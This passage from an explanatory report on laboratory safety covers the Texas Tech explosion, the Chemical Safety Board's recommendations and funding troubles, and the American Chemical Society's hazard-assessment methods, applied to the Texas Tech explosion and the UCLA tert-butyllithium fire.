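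The agency called this a missed opportunity, because PIs depend on grants, which a funder can end. Events after the explosion support this view. All ALERT universities agreed to stop work with explosives until independent experts could review their written procedures. The pause lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten elsewhere. Matthew Clark, who ran the DHS university programmes, told Kemsley that the department had always required researchers to follow their universities' rules but had never asked for proof. The department extended the new oversight to all 12 of its research centres, which involved some 200 institutions. From 2011, its agreements required universities to identify the hazards of proposed research, make sure faculty supervised students, and have outside experts review safety practices. Within ALERT, a review board would visit each laboratory every year and could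 stop work if serious problems remained, a power Texas Tech's safety office had never had.

### Fiefdoms and the organisation chart

The chemistry department's safety adviser and the university's inspector checked the department's 118 laboratories and often found violations. They reported these to the PI and the department chair, but often nothing happened. The CSB found that research groups at Texas Tech operated as "fiefdoms", a word it borrowed from a 1990 book chapter on academic departments. Some PIs thought that inspectors who reported violations to the chair were "building a case" against them. Some said the recommended changes were beyond their control because they could not "babysit" their students.

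The PIs' students decided for themselves when to wear goggles, based on how dangerous a task seemed. Several relied on ordinary prescription glasses, which lack side shields and are not made to withstand an impact. The PIs made similar choices about their own protection. Brown's decision to take off his goggles was therefore consistent with the laboratory's habits.

The university's reporting lines made it harder for the safety office to challenge any of this. PIs answered to their department chair, who answered to a dean and then to the provost, the university's chief academic officer. The vice president for research could also influence PIs through research policy and internal funds. But the safety office belonged to the facilities department and reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no authority over professors. Nobody expected it to send its inspection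 reports to the provost or the vice president for research. It could tell a PI and a chair about a violation, but if they did nothing, it had no direct way to reach anyone who could make them act.

After the accident, Texas Tech moved the safety office under the vice president for research, so the office could report problems to someone with authority over PIs. That change alone would not have stopped the experiment, because an inspector checking for missing goggles and unlabelled bottles is unlikely to learn that two students plan to make 10 grams of a compound the following week.

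### Was the student to blame?

Taylor Eighmy, the vice president for research, told Kemsley that Brown bore some "culpability" for carelessness, but conceded that the university's safety culture had also been too weak. The records she obtained support both points. Other researchers in the laboratory said that Brown's workspace was disorganised and that he did not label things. One said that Brown had begun scaling up syntheses in June 2009, first to between 1 and 3 grams and then to 5. When this researcher objected, Brown reportedly replied that things were "just fine". Another had seen him carry up to several grams of explosive compounds across campus in glass vials in his backpack or coat pocket, even after someone told him that a metal container would be better. After the explosion, officers removed several vials from his home, including one marked "TATP", probably triacetone triperoxide,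 a highly unstable explosive. Brown said that he had absent-mindedly left vials in his pockets.

The CSB's case study doesn't mention the earlier scale-ups or the vials. According to the case study, the students went from 300 milligrams to 10 grams in about a month. This is compatible with the other researcher's account, because the CSB describes only the work on the nickel compound, which began in December, and Brown may have made larger amounts of other compounds before then. If so, he had been handling grams of explosives for six months without an accident, and 10 grams may not have seemed like much of an increase. Charles Wight, a chemist at the University of Utah, thought the students had become complacent for this reason.

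The CSB argues that investigators pay too much attention to the people closest to an accident. It cites the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which holds that correcting the immediate cause prevents only an identical accident, while correcting an underlying cause can prevent many others. If Texas Tech had only disciplined Brown, the limit would have remained unwritten and the next student would have been just as free to exceed it.

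This argument is about how to prevent accidents, and it doesn't show that Brown was careful. But much of the evidence against him also counts against the laboratory. At least one colleague knew about the larger batches and apparently told neither PI. None of the researchers the university interviewed reported any training in handling explosives. Other laboratories left less to the individual. Wight's group limited sensitive explosives to 10 milligrams. Los Alamos National Laboratory had not allowed the chemist Michael Hiskey to make more than half a gram, even in a building designed for the purpose, and everyone there used goggles and blast shields at all times. A former group leader there said that in such laboratories a second researcher commonly reviewed a proposed reaction before anyone ran it. Butler said that newcomers usually start with less sensitive explosives, and that laboratories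 give careless ones other work or dismiss them. Such a laboratory might have reassigned or dismissed someone with Brown's habits before he could make 10 grams of an explosive.

The CSB admits that written rules do not necessarily stop researchers from breaking them. Brown had ignored a colleague's objection and advice about his glass vials, so he might have ignored a written limit as well unless somebody checked how much he was making.

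### Four recommendations and what became of them

The CSB issued four recommendations and has since closed them all as satisfactorily carried out. It addressed none of them to DHS, presumably because the department had already changed its terms.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked OSHA to publicise its findings and to issue a bulletin warning laboratories about physical hazards. Instead of issuing the bulletin, OSHA revised an appendix to the Laboratory Standard, adding seven lessons from the case study and more emphasis on physical hazards, according to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. OSHA argued that this would have a "much greater impact" because universities use the standard to write their plans. That is plausible, and the CSB accepted it in September 2013. But the appendix is not mandatory, and the binding part of the standard still does not require a laboratory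 to evaluate the risk of an explosion.

The CSB also recommended that the American Chemical Society develop guidance on assessing hazards in research laboratories, and judged that the Society's 2015 guide exceeded this recommendation.

The other two recommendations were for Texas Tech. In one, the CSB asked the university to extend its chemical hygiene plan to physical hazards and to verify that people at every level followed it. The university published a revised plan in January 2013, with a section on physical hazards and potentially explosive materials, and updated it in April 2015. It also required everyone working in a laboratory to complete training on the plan and an assessment. The CSB closed the recommendation in June 2015 based on the plan and the training, although neither is a check on what people do in the laboratory afterward.

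The CSB also asked for a system for reporting accidents and near misses, with one person responsible for making sure the reports led to action. In 2014, Texas Tech introduced an online form for reporting unsafe conditions and near misses, anonymously if people wish. It publishes the lessons from accidents on a website, and a new assistant vice president is responsible for following them up. The CSB closed this recommendation on the same day as the one on the plan. It based its decision on the system's existence and gave no figures on how many people had used it.

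Texas Tech made other changes that the CSB had not asked for. Soon after the accident, Hope-Weeks told the university that her students would write up their experimental protocols, she and the safety office would review them, and she and the students would sign the final versions. Her laboratory acquired blast shields and a safe for explosives. According to Kemsley, a university working group recommended including safety information in professors' promotion and tenure files. That might influence PIs more than another inspection, because they care a great deal about tenure.

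### The CSB's own future

The CSB has been under threat of closure for much of the past two years. In 2025, the White House proposed to end its funding by 30 September 2026, as The Spokesman-Review reported, and the agency itself requested no money. Congress kept it open. The President's 2027 proposal is the sixth attempt to defund it since 2017, according to Sherwood (2026) in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*. The administration told Sherwood that the CSB is unconstitutional because it is independent of the President, and that it duplicates the work of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency. The CSB's staff reply that no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters. The Texas Tech case partly supports them. OSHA had not investigated the explosion by August 2010, when a safety consultant told Kemsley that it typically steps in only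 after a death, several hospitalisations or an unusually high accident rate.

The latest proposal came before Congress just as the CSB began one of its largest investigations. On 26 May 2026, a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (Rush, 2026) describes the agency's first findings, released in August. Ten months before the failure, an inspection contractor had reported that the tank was not fit for continued service unless its problems were corrected, but the company neither repaired it nor took it out of use.

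The House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill on 3 June by 35 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Interior and Environment Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give the CSB $8 million, which the committee's Democrats note is $6 million less than in 2026. Congress had not finished its spending bills by the end of November, and a stopgap law was keeping the government open until 11 December (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

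The CSB is also short of members, with only two since July 2025 instead of the five required by law, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists. In May 2026 an official in the inspector general's office listed the vacancies among the agency's main challenges. Both remaining members' terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness*. The members vote on whether a recipient has carried out a recommendation, so the agency will have nobody to make that decision unless the President and the Senate appoint replacements.

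## The American Chemical Society guide and its rules for changed experiments

The CSB cannot write rules for laboratories, so much depended on how the American Chemical Society acted on the recommendation it had accepted. The Society gave the work to its Committee on Chemical Safety, which set up a 12-member task force under Kimberly Jeskie, a hazard analysis expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One member, Dominick Casadonte, came from Texas Tech.

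The task force released a first version on 10 September 2013, at the Society's national meeting in Indianapolis. In the Society's press release, *American Chemical Society issues guidelines for safer research laboratories* (2013), Jeskie said that people in research laboratories often miss hazards when they devise experiments, "especially physical hazards". The CSB had found that OSHA's Laboratory Standard and Texas Tech's plan also did not adequately cover physical hazards. The Society later called this version a draft. It posted the final text in May 2015, after addressing comments from people who had used the draft, and told readers to expect clarifications but no new content. Moss (2015), who covered the CSB's public meeting for the Society, reported that CSB staff proposed that July to close the recommendation because the Society had exceeded it.

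A web version followed in July 2016. Stuart (2016), in *Hazard Assessment in Research Laboratories web version*, called it a "living site" and asked for feedback. It offers templates and examples for all five of the guide's methods, according to The Synergist's *New Web Resource Focuses on Hazard Assessment in Research Laboratories*. The guide itself does not seem to have changed since 2015, since the American Chemical Society's summary page mentions no later edition.

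### From scope to lessons learned

The American Chemical Society describes hazard analysis as a cycle that runs alongside the scientific method. Researchers define the scope of the work, identify its hazards, evaluate them, choose controls, do the work within those controls, and use what they learn to improve the next analysis.

Defining the scope means deciding which task or group of tasks to analyse, and the task force warns that people often skip this step. A university might analyse everything that happens in one room, everything one person does, or each experimental procedure separately. It can also combine these, for example by analysing a whole room and then separately analysing any work with pyrophoric chemicals.

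The scope of a hazard analysis can determine whether anyone looks at the dangerous step. Someone who reviewed only the chemical reaction in Sangji's experiment at UCLA might have approved it, because the chemistry was sound. The danger was in moving one ingredient from a bottle to a flask. At Texas Tech, the compound exploded when Brown came back to stir it after breaking up the lumps. An analysis of the synthesis alone could easily have left out both steps.

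Before starting work, researchers should check that the controls are in place and that everyone involved has enough training to work independently. If they then find something unexpected, they should pause and consider whether the hazard analysis still holds. Brown saw unexpected lumps in his product, but he had no hazard analysis to reconsider.

After the experiment, researchers should ask whether an unforeseen hazard appeared, whether each control worked as expected and whether there were near misses. This step is meant to capture experiences like Hurley's stuck plungers at UCLA and the accidental 30 grams of explosive at Texas Tech.

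### The five methods and the industrial chart

The task force thought researchers would reject any method that got in the way of their work. It therefore looked for methods that left researchers free "to conduct discovery science", helped the PI keep the group safe, covered many kinds of hazard, and were easy to use at a rapid pace. Institutions also had to be able to adapt the methods, and each method had to produce a document that researchers would find useful enough to keep with their research records.

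The American Chemical Society settled on five methods:

- control banding, which sorts work into a few hazard levels, each with a fixed set of controls;
- job hazard analysis, which goes through a task step by step;
- what-if analysis, which is structured brainstorming about what could go wrong;
- checklists;
- structured development of SOPs, which can draw on the other four.

A laboratory can combine the guide's methods, for instance by using control banding for a whole room and what-if analysis for an unfamiliar experiment there. The guide is more than 130 pages long, but each method has a one-page summary for people who want to start right away.

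These choices only partly match industrial practice. In the chart that the CSB reprinted, the Center for Chemical Process Safety recommends three methods for research and development: what-if analysis, relative ranking (comparing processes by how dangerous they are) and preliminary hazard analysis (an early, broad look at the main hazards). It does not recommend safety reviews, checklists, what-if analysis combined with a checklist, or HazOp (a systematic search for deviations from a planned process) for this work. What-if analysis is the only method on both the Center's list and the task force's, although control banding is somewhat similar to relative ranking. The task force chose checklists despite the Center's view, and it included HazOp in its chapter on what-if analysis.

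The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. The Center recommends both checklists and HazOp for pilot plants, where engineers have already designed a process. Neither helps much when a project has barely begun, because checklists rely on earlier experience and HazOp examines deviations from an existing plan. But university research also uses many established techniques. Sangji's supplier had published instructions for the transfer that killed her, and someone could have turned them into a checklist. The Texas Tech students had no comparable experience to draw on for 10 grams of their nickel compound, so the Center's advice against checklists seems right for them.

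### How to rate a risk

Several of the methods ask users to rate each risk, so that they can deal with the worst ones first. In an appendix, the American Chemical Society gives this formula:

Risk rating = severity of consequences × probability of occurrence

The probability value is 0 if the hazard is not present, 1 for a rare event (1–10%), 2 for a possible one (10–50%), 3 for a likely one (50–90%) and 4 for one that is almost certain (90–100%). For severity, the Society offers a linear scale and a weighted one. Both also take account of damage to property, work and reputation, but the descriptions of injuries are the most important here:

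| Severity | Injuries | Linear value | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | None | 1 | 1 |
| Minor | Minor | 2 | 5 |
| Moderate | Moderate to life-impacting | 3 | 10 |
| High | Life-threatening from a single exposure | 4 | 20 |

The rating then falls into one of four levels. A low risk is acceptable and needs only monitoring. A medium risk needs corrective action and perhaps more controls. A high risk is tolerable only with strict controls and regular oversight. A critical risk is intolerable and needs senior management's attention.

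Sangji's transfer shows how much the choice of scale matters. Spilling tert-butyllithium can kill, so the severity is high. Hurley said a plunger stuck in about one transfer in 20, and most of those transfers presumably ended without a spill, so the probability rating is "rare" at most. On the linear scale, the risk rating is 4 × 1 = 4, which is low, and the laboratory could have carried on as before. On the weighted scale, it is 20 × 1 = 20, which is high. The task force introduced the weighted scale because the linear one gives a rare but deadly event the same rating as a harmless one that is certain to happen.

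The weighted scale also gives some protection against wrong guesses about probability. The Texas Tech students believed hexane would keep their compound from exploding, so they would probably have called an explosion rare. Ten grams of explosive would then have been rated low risk on the linear scale but high risk on the weighted scale. The higher rating would have depended on their recognising that an explosion could be life-threatening. If they had decided there was no explosion hazard, they would have entered a zero, and the rating would have been zero on either scale.

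The probability scale, however, is too coarse for serious accidents. Its lowest band starts at 1%, and most laboratories would find a 1% chance of killing someone in an experiment appalling. The task force also does not specify whether the percentages apply to one experiment, a year or some other period.

The task force calls the linear values arbitrary and lets each institution choose its own. It also acknowledges that ratings vary more between users than yes-or-no answers do, and that people need more training to rate risks consistently. The ratings are therefore best used to decide what to examine first, and are a poor basis for deciding that something is safe.

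### Checklists and structured procedures

Researchers and safety staff already use checklists more than any of the other methods, according to the American Chemical Society. Some checklists cover the steps of one well-understood task. Others contain broader questions, such as whether the work involves explosives, whose answers show where closer analysis is needed.

The task force modeled the first kind on Peter Pronovost's five-step checklist for preventing infections when doctors place lines into intensive-care patients. The checklist worked partly because hospital administrators allowed nurses to stop a doctor who skipped a step. A graduate student who finds a step missing from a professor's experiment needs similar backing.

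The guide reprints advice from the surgeon Atul Gawande that a checklist should usually have five to nine items, fit on one page and include the steps that are most dangerous to skip. A checklist for Sangji's transfer could have been that short:

- Is the amount small enough for a syringe, or does it need a cannula?
- Will the syringe be no more than half full?
- Is the bottle clamped upright?
- Does the needle reach the liquid?
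- Is the researcher wearing a flame-resistant coat?

The guide's own general laboratory checklist is very different, with more than 100 items. One item covers whether people wear suitable lab coats, which would have exposed a problem at UCLA, but none covers how to transfer a liquid that ignites in air. The task force recognises that people tend to consider only the questions in front of them, so they can easily miss a hazard that isn't on the list.

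Structured development of SOPs is the most thorough and slowest of the five methods. The researcher fills in a table with 12 rows, covering subjects such as materials, equipment, human factors, waste and the effects of a change in design. For each row, they record what could go wrong, what they can learn from the literature and experienced colleagues, and how they plan to control the hazard. They then consider less likely events and prepare a second plan. They also look at combinations of hazards, because two manageable hazards can be dangerous together.

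The task force's example is an experiment with carbon monoxide, a toxic and extremely flammable gas that comes in pressurised cylinders. A fairly new graduate student with limited English is doing the experiment for the first time. The language barrier makes a gas leak more dangerous, because the student might misunderstand a safety instruction and then be unable to call for help. The suggested precautions include buying the smallest practical amount of gas, fitting a flow restrictor to the cylinder, testing the connections for leaks, keeping electrical outlets outside the fume hood and never working alone. The student should also practise with harmless materials or on a smaller scale. The researcher turns the finished table into a standard operating procedure, which a supervisor and other laboratory workers review.

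This method takes time, and the American Chemical Society advises people to gain experience with simpler methods first. It also warns that anyone who wants a "quick-and-dirty" answer should choose another method. A laboratory would probably soon give up if it tried to use this method for every experiment, but it might find the effort worthwhile for its most dangerous procedures.

### What counts as a change

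Change control means deciding whether a hazard analysis still holds after the experiment changes, since the analysis covered only the original version. In 2011, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found no guidelines on how laboratories should do this. The task force later devoted a short chapter of its guide to change control, and the CSB noted the chapter's practical examples when it closed its recommendation.

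The American Chemical Society's rule is that when the work changes, researchers compare the change with the current hazard analysis and decide whether the analysis is still sufficient. The society lists 16 kinds of change that might matter. Some are obviously chemical, such as a different solvent, a new reactant or a larger scale. Others are easier to overlook, including older materials, a more humid room, a missing piece of equipment, the loss of an experienced colleague, and stress or fatigue.

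Several of these changes had taken place before Sangji's second run at UCLA. She was tripling the scale, Hurley had left the university, and her new tert-butyllithium solution had a slightly different concentration. She adjusted the volume for the new concentration, but nobody considered how the other changes affected her safety.

A small change to an experiment can have large effects. In one of the task force's examples, someone moves a plastic gas-drying column to a system that runs at a much higher pressure, which could make the column explode. In another, researchers replaced a nonflammable hydrogen mixture in a glove box with pure hydrogen, and an explosion followed. Someone who only glanced at the list of materials could have missed this change, because hydrogen was present both before and after.

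The task force gives two main reasons why people miss changes like these. The first is what it calls "unconscious incompetence", or not knowing what you don't know. People who do not understand why a control is there are unlikely to notice when a change makes it inadequate. The second is that people perceive risk differently, and a mistaken view of the risk can become stronger if they keep using a poor control and nobody challenges it. Brown's earlier gram-scale batches may have had this effect on him.

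Gradual change is especially hard to notice. For a chemist who has already made 5 grams safely, 10 grams is only twice as much, but it is 100 times the 100 milligrams covered by the written analysis. That is a good reason to compare each new experiment with the analysis instead of with the previous experiment.

### Thresholds and the limits after Texas Tech

The task force suggests setting thresholds in advance, making sure everyone understands them, and naming the person who can authorise work beyond them. Some thresholds come from regulations, such as those on new X-ray equipment. Laboratories must set others themselves, and the American Chemical Society gives the scaling up of explosives as an example. The task force also suggests periodic reviews, an easy way to revise an analysis, and visits from researchers outside the project who can ask questions. It reports that organisations have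 found these strategies effective but offers no data.

A threshold makes change control easier because students only have to know when they are about to cross it, not judge whether a change is dangerous. At Texas Tech, supervision had depended on students' own judgement of when to ask.

After the explosion, the review board for the ALERT programme recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams of explosive compound in all participating laboratories. According to the CSB, the board followed Navy guidelines, under which 500 milligrams can injure a person but not permanently. The Texas Tech PIs were unwilling to accept even that risk and set a limit of 50 milligrams in their own laboratories. A university committee put this limit in writing, unlike the old one. Brown had about 5 grams in his mortar, 10 times the programme's new limit and 100 times Texas Tech's.

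The review board based its limit on how badly an explosion could hurt someone, not on how likely one was. The limit is therefore useful even when researchers are wrong about the chemistry. A 50-milligram sample can do far less damage than a 5-gram one, whether or not hexane keeps the compound from exploding.

A low limit can make testing difficult, however. In the students' impact test, 50 milligrams is enough for only two or three drops of the hammer, probably too few for a meaningful result. Students would have to combine results from different batches, which is what Brown and his colleague were trying to avoid. If students have no way to get permission to make more, some may be tempted to exceed the limit without telling anyone. According to the CSB, the Department of Energy lets its contractors request exemptions from mandatory explosives rules. The request must be in writing, an experienced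 engineer reviews it, and an approved request must include plans for dealing with any added risk.

A limit in milligrams is also of little use if nobody weighs the product, and the Texas Tech students never did. A single limit doesn't suit every explosive either, since some are much more sensitive than others. George Mason University's *hazard assessments* page lists other triggers for a new assessment, including powerful lasers, nanomaterials and any chemical that no existing assessment covers. The last of these would apply to a new reagent, but it would not have applied to Sangji's second run, in which she used more of the same one. The university also tells staff and students to complete an assessment before any new experimental procedure, but they have to decide whether tripling the quantity makes a procedure new.

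### If everything changes, what is there to control?

Many researchers would object that change control belongs in factories, where a process stays the same for months and any change is easy to notice. In a laboratory, change is the purpose of the work. The task force calls research "synonymous with change", and the National Research Council's handbook makes a similar point. If every change needed approval, research would become much slower, and people would probably stop reporting changes.

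This is a good argument against reviewing every change, but the task force only asks researchers to check each change against the existing analysis, which may take just a moment. They can make this easier by writing the analysis to cover a range of conditions. An analysis might allow any of four solvents, temperatures up to 60°C and no more than 50 milligrams of product. A chemist could then run dozens of different experiments without asking anyone, and would need a new review only to go outside that range.

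The objection is harder to answer when nobody knows which conditions matter. The lumps at Texas Tech may have contained impurities or a more dangerous crystal form, and a student writing a hazard analysis might not have thought to include either. Involving more people helps because one of them may have seen something similar, though perhaps nobody has if the compound is truly new.

The American Chemical Society suggests that groups new to hazard analysis assume that people don't know what they don't know, and proceed carefully on a small scale, perhaps with extra protective equipment. This is also sensible advice for experienced chemists working with a new compound, because a small scale limits the damage even if they fail to predict what will go wrong. If Brown had been stirring 50 milligrams, he probably wouldn't have lost any fingers, even if he had made the same mistake about hexane.

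## Job hazard analysis

In a job hazard analysis (JHA), researchers divide a task into steps and write down the hazards, the risk and the controls for each step. The American Chemical Society describes it as a way of looking at the worker, the task, the tools and the surroundings together. The method takes little training and suits tasks whose steps people already know, such as moving a liquid from a bottle to a flask.

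A JHA is easy to confuse with a standard operating procedure (SOP), which people follow to do a task correctly and safely. They write a JHA to work out what could go wrong at each step and what to do about it. UCLA's SOP form, which Baudendistel quotes, had one section for the hazards of the whole process and another for the step-by-step protocol, so a researcher could fill in both correctly without considering which step was dangerous.

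Bulletin AL-134, which Harran at first called his laboratory's SOP, has a related weakness. Aldrich gives sound instructions, but often for reasons that have little to do with injury. It tells chemists not to tip the bottle, because the liquid damages the rubber seal, and not to pull the plunger, because that causes leaks and gas bubbles. The instructions don't mention that the plunger can come out, so a chemist who isn't worried about a few bubbles might pull it anyway. The writer of a JHA would have had to list a hazard next to the step of pulling the plunger.

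A JHA can also leave some hazards to an SOP. In the American Chemical Society's example, a JHA for a process that uses benzene lists the precautions against fire and refers the reader to the laboratory's benzene SOP for the cancer risk. The steps of a finished JHA can become the experimental procedure.

### When to write one, and who writes it

The American Chemical Society suggests a JHA when the work could cause severe injury, even if it never has, or when one simple mistake could do so. It also suggests one when the work is new, has changed, or is complicated enough to need written instructions, and when a student is new to the laboratory. Idaho State University's *Job Hazard Analysis* adds infrequent jobs and jobs with a history of near misses. The University of Delaware's *Job Hazard Analysis* requires one for every hazardous chemical operation. That leaves less to individual judgement,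 but people who have to write dozens of JHAs may start copying old ones.

Sangji's second run met almost all these criteria. Tert-butyllithium could kill her, and pulling the syringe plunger slightly too far was enough to release it. She had been in the laboratory for 11 weeks, had apparently done the reaction there only once, and was tripling the scale. Ding told Baudendistel that the procedure was "very complicated" for someone at her level, though not difficult for anyone who followed the instructions.

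The American Chemical Society says the people who will do the work should start the JHA, because they know the work best and are more likely to use a document they wrote themselves. Novices need guidance, and even experienced researchers should ask for help rating hazards outside their field. Before writing anything, researchers should search the literature, ask about accidents and near misses, and discuss the work at a group meeting. Watching somebody carry out the task, or a dry run of it, can also help. The PI then comments on the table, and both the PI and the researcher sign it.

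Virginia Tech's *Hazard Assessments* allows the PI to delegate writing the assessment but not approving it. If the controls still leave a risk of serious injury or death, researchers must consult the safety office before they begin. The university also lists particular hazards that call for a consultation, including pyrophoric gases but not pyrophoric liquids. An experiment like Sangji's would therefore probably come under the general rule, which depends on somebody recognising that the remaining risk is serious.

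### What goes into the table

The American Chemical Society's template has four columns:

- the steps of the work, in order;
- the hazards of each step;
- the risk level;
- the controls.

Below them are a short checklist of common hazards, such as falls and chemical exposure, and spaces for the PI's comments and the signatures.

A single word such as "fire" in the hazards column is not much use. The Society wants each hazard scenario to cover five things, which for Sangji's transfer might be:

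- the place: the front edge of a crowded fume hood;
- who or what is exposed: the researcher's hands and torso;
- the trigger: the plunger comes out of the syringe;
- the outcome: the liquid ignites and causes severe or fatal burns;
- contributing factors: a nearly full syringe, a tipped bottle, synthetic clothing and little experience.

These details make it easier to choose controls. For example, knowing the trigger gives a reason to change the equipment, while a flame-resistant coat would only make the outcome less severe.

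The Society's completed example deals with neutralizing leftover acid. A volumetric flask, which has a long, narrow neck, holds 200 ml of concentrated acetic acid, 150 ml of water and two dissolved salts. The researcher pours the mixture into a beaker, filling it no more than a third of the way, and stirs the mixture in an ice bath. The researcher then slowly adds sodium hydroxide until the pH is between 5 and 9, and lets the mixture cool and give off gas before pouring it into a waste container.

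The main hazards of pouring are spills, fumes and skin contact, and the controls are a fume hood, goggles, gloves, a lab coat and a spill kit. Adding the sodium hydroxide has a moderate risk because the reaction produces heat, while the other three steps have a low to moderate risk. The researcher runs the sodium hydroxide down a stirring rod to avoid splashes and pauses if the temperature approaches 90°C. If the heat gets out of control, the researcher lowers the hood's glass front, leaves the room and tells the PI.

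The example includes a comment from the PI, who warns against ever neutralizing anything in a volumetric flask, because the narrow neck traps heat and gas and the contents can shoot out. The PI also asks whether the mixture needs neutralizing at all. One of the salts, zinc sulfate, harms aquatic life, so the mixture can't go down the drain anyway. The task may have been unnecessary, and nothing in the four rows would have alerted the researcher to that. Someone who works through a task step by step tends to take the task for granted, and so can easily overlook elimination, the first level of the hierarchy of controls.

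### A table for the UCLA transfer

For Sangji's transfer of 159.5 ml of tert-butyllithium solution, a JHA might have looked like this, with a fifth column added to show which controls were already in the supplier's bulletin:

| Step | Hazards | Risk level | Controls | In AL-134? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the equipment | Plunger comes out of a nearly full syringe | High | Use a cannula for 50 ml or more; never fill a syringe more than halfway | Cannula yes, half-full limit no |
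| Prepare the syringe | Air or moisture makes the plunger stick; liquid leaks | High | Dry the parts in an oven, flush with nitrogen, test for leaks | Yes |
| Set up the bottle | Bottle slips; only one hand is free for the syringe | High | Hold the bottle upright in a ring support; use a needle 1–2 feet long | Yes |
| Fill the syringe | Plunger comes out and liquid ignites | High | Let nitrogen pressure move the plunger; do not pull | Yes |
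| Move the syringe to the flask | Liquid drips from the needle | High | Draw a little inert gas into the needle first | No |
| Draw more liquid | Residue makes the plunger stick | High | Use a clean, dry syringe for each draw | Yes |
| Prepare for a spill | Clothing or nearby material catches fire | High | Wear a flame-resistant coat; remove combustibles; keep powdered lime within reach | No |

Aldrich's AL-134 covers five of the seven steps, at least in part. The half-full limit and the inert gas in the needle come from much more recent guidance by Sacramento State. For spills, Aldrich's companion bulletin, *Handling Pyrophoric Reagents* (1995), provides two of the precautions, which are to keep combustible materials away and to have powdered lime within arm's length to smother the liquid. It also restricts these chemicals to "fully qualified and experienced" workers who have read AL-134.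 Neither bulletin mentions a flame-resistant coat, though the label on the bottle called for "suitable protective clothing".

The choice of equipment matters most. A researcher who chose a cannula could have dropped most of the rows about syringes, but would then have needed to analyse the cannula transfer, which can also cause a fire.

The risk column is little help here in deciding which step to deal with first. Any large spill could kill, so every step gets the same rating.

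### Bad habits, missing steps and disagreements about risk

Sangji would have written this table, and she had apparently learned the transfer from Hurley. She might have listed "fill the 60 ml syringe" and "pull the plunger gently" as safe steps. The laboratory's bad habits would then have been in a signed document, and the next newcomer would have had even less reason to question them.

The PI's review should prevent this, but Baudendistel's interviews suggest that Harran might have missed some of the problems. The day after the fire, he demonstrated a syringe transfer to university officials. Joel Aplin, a deputy fire marshal, remembered the needle as one and a half to two inches long, about as short as Sangji's. Wheatley, the chemical safety officer, recalled Harran calling Sangji's method appropriate. Harran also told Cal/OSHA that he normally drew about 40 ml into a 60 ml syringe, filling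 it well over halfway. But he thought a cannula would have prevented the accident, so he might have suggested one if he had seen a table with "159.5 ml" at the top.

Other people could have helped too. Andrew Roberts, a graduate student who had never used tert-butyllithium, said after the fire that a cannula was better for larger volumes. Ding knew the two-times rule. If Sangji had gone through her table at a group meeting, Roberts and Ding might have corrected its most dangerous part. But Roberts also said it was fairly common to hold the bottle by hand when drawing 30 ml or more, so the group might well have approved that practice.

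Comparing the plan with the supplier's instructions would have been more reliable than asking colleagues. William Peck, who managed laboratory inspections, had degrees in zoology and industrial hygiene and had never seen AL-134 before the fire. After reading it, he concluded that Sangji's transfer did not fully follow it, and he separately questioned the size of the syringe. Knowing that the transfer had gone wrong must have made the problems easier to see, but he did not need to be a synthetic chemist to notice them. The literature search was probably the most valuable part of the method at UCLA, though it is easy to skip when a colleague seems to know the answer.

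The American Chemical Society warns that people who don't pay close attention can miss steps and the hazards that go with them. Its own example shows how this could happen, because it lists pouring the acid as a single step with mostly general precautions. Someone at UCLA who used that example as a model might have written "transfer tert-butyllithium" on one line, followed by "fume hood, goggles, gloves, lab coat". The coat would have been an improvement, but the analysis would have omitted the syringe, the needle and the position of the bottle. Very long tables would not solve this, because the Society expects researchers to ignore a JHA that is too narrow and confining.

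A dry run could have revealed some of these missing details. If Sangji had practised with a harmless liquid and the same equipment, she would have found, even without having read the bulletin, that the needle didn't reach the liquid in an upright bottle and that she had to tip the bottle with one hand and pull the plunger with the other.

People also rate risks differently depending on their experience, knowledge and tolerance for danger. Hurley described his earlier spills as "nothing of any consequence", so he might have expected the next one to be harmless too. The Society says that only people who know a hazard thoroughly should rate it numerically. But at UCLA, the person with the most practice might have rated the transfer as low risk because of that practice.

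The Society also wants laboratories to review a JHA after any near miss. If Harran's group had had one for this transfer, and Hurley had reported his stuck and dislodged plungers, the group would have had a reason to change it.

### The hindsight objection

A good hazard analysis is easy to write after an accident, so a critic could fairly say that the UCLA table shows only that its author knows how the experiment ended. The table has a row for choosing the equipment because we now know that the syringe failed. In December 2008, a chemist might have worried more about the solvents or the vinyl bromide. Many chemists had also used plastic syringes or held bottles by hand without starting a fire, so they had some reason to think the method was safe.

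This is not a serious problem, because most of the controls do not come from the accident investigation. Aldrich had published the controls marked "yes" in the table in a bulletin by March 1997, more than 11 years before the fire, so a chemist could have written most of the table before the fire. Harran told Baudendistel that almost every shipment of tert-butyllithium came with a copy of the bulletin. Hurley said he would take it out of the packaging and put it aside.

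The exact hazard was harder to foresee. Aldrich had not warned that a plunger could come out, so someone would have had to learn that from Hurley or work it out. But a chemist who followed the bulletin to avoid leaks and bubbles would also have been much less likely to pull the plunger out.

The information was available, but a JHA might not have made anyone use it. Harran knew about the bulletin and followed it only loosely, and Ding was wary of pressurising the bottle. Sangji's group might have written down the recommended method and then decided against it. Nobody can say how likely a JHA was to save Sangji's life. It would at least have given her, Hurley and Harran an occasion to compare their method with the supplier's recommendations, and there is no sign that they did so before the fire.

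Job hazard analysis works best when somebody already understands the dangers and people can list the task's steps in advance. It protects people much less when nobody knows whether a control works. At Texas Tech, a student could have entered "break up the lumps" as the step, "explosion" as the hazard and "keep the compound wet with hexane" as the control. The row would have looked complete, but the students had no bulletin to check it against.

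## What-if analysis and HazOp

A job hazard analysis includes a control for each step, but the form doesn't require anyone to ask whether the control will work. In a what-if analysis, people who know the experiment ask such questions in a structured brainstorming session. They consider what could go wrong, then judge how likely each scenario is and what would follow. The American Chemical Society considers the method easy to learn because people already think this way. For example, a driver on an icy road slows down after wondering what would happen if they braked hard.

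### How a what-if review works

The team first decides on the scope, which is often a single piece of equipment or several that share a gas line. Teams tend to leave out maintenance to save time. The Society suggests including complicated maintenance, since the people needed to analyze it are already there.

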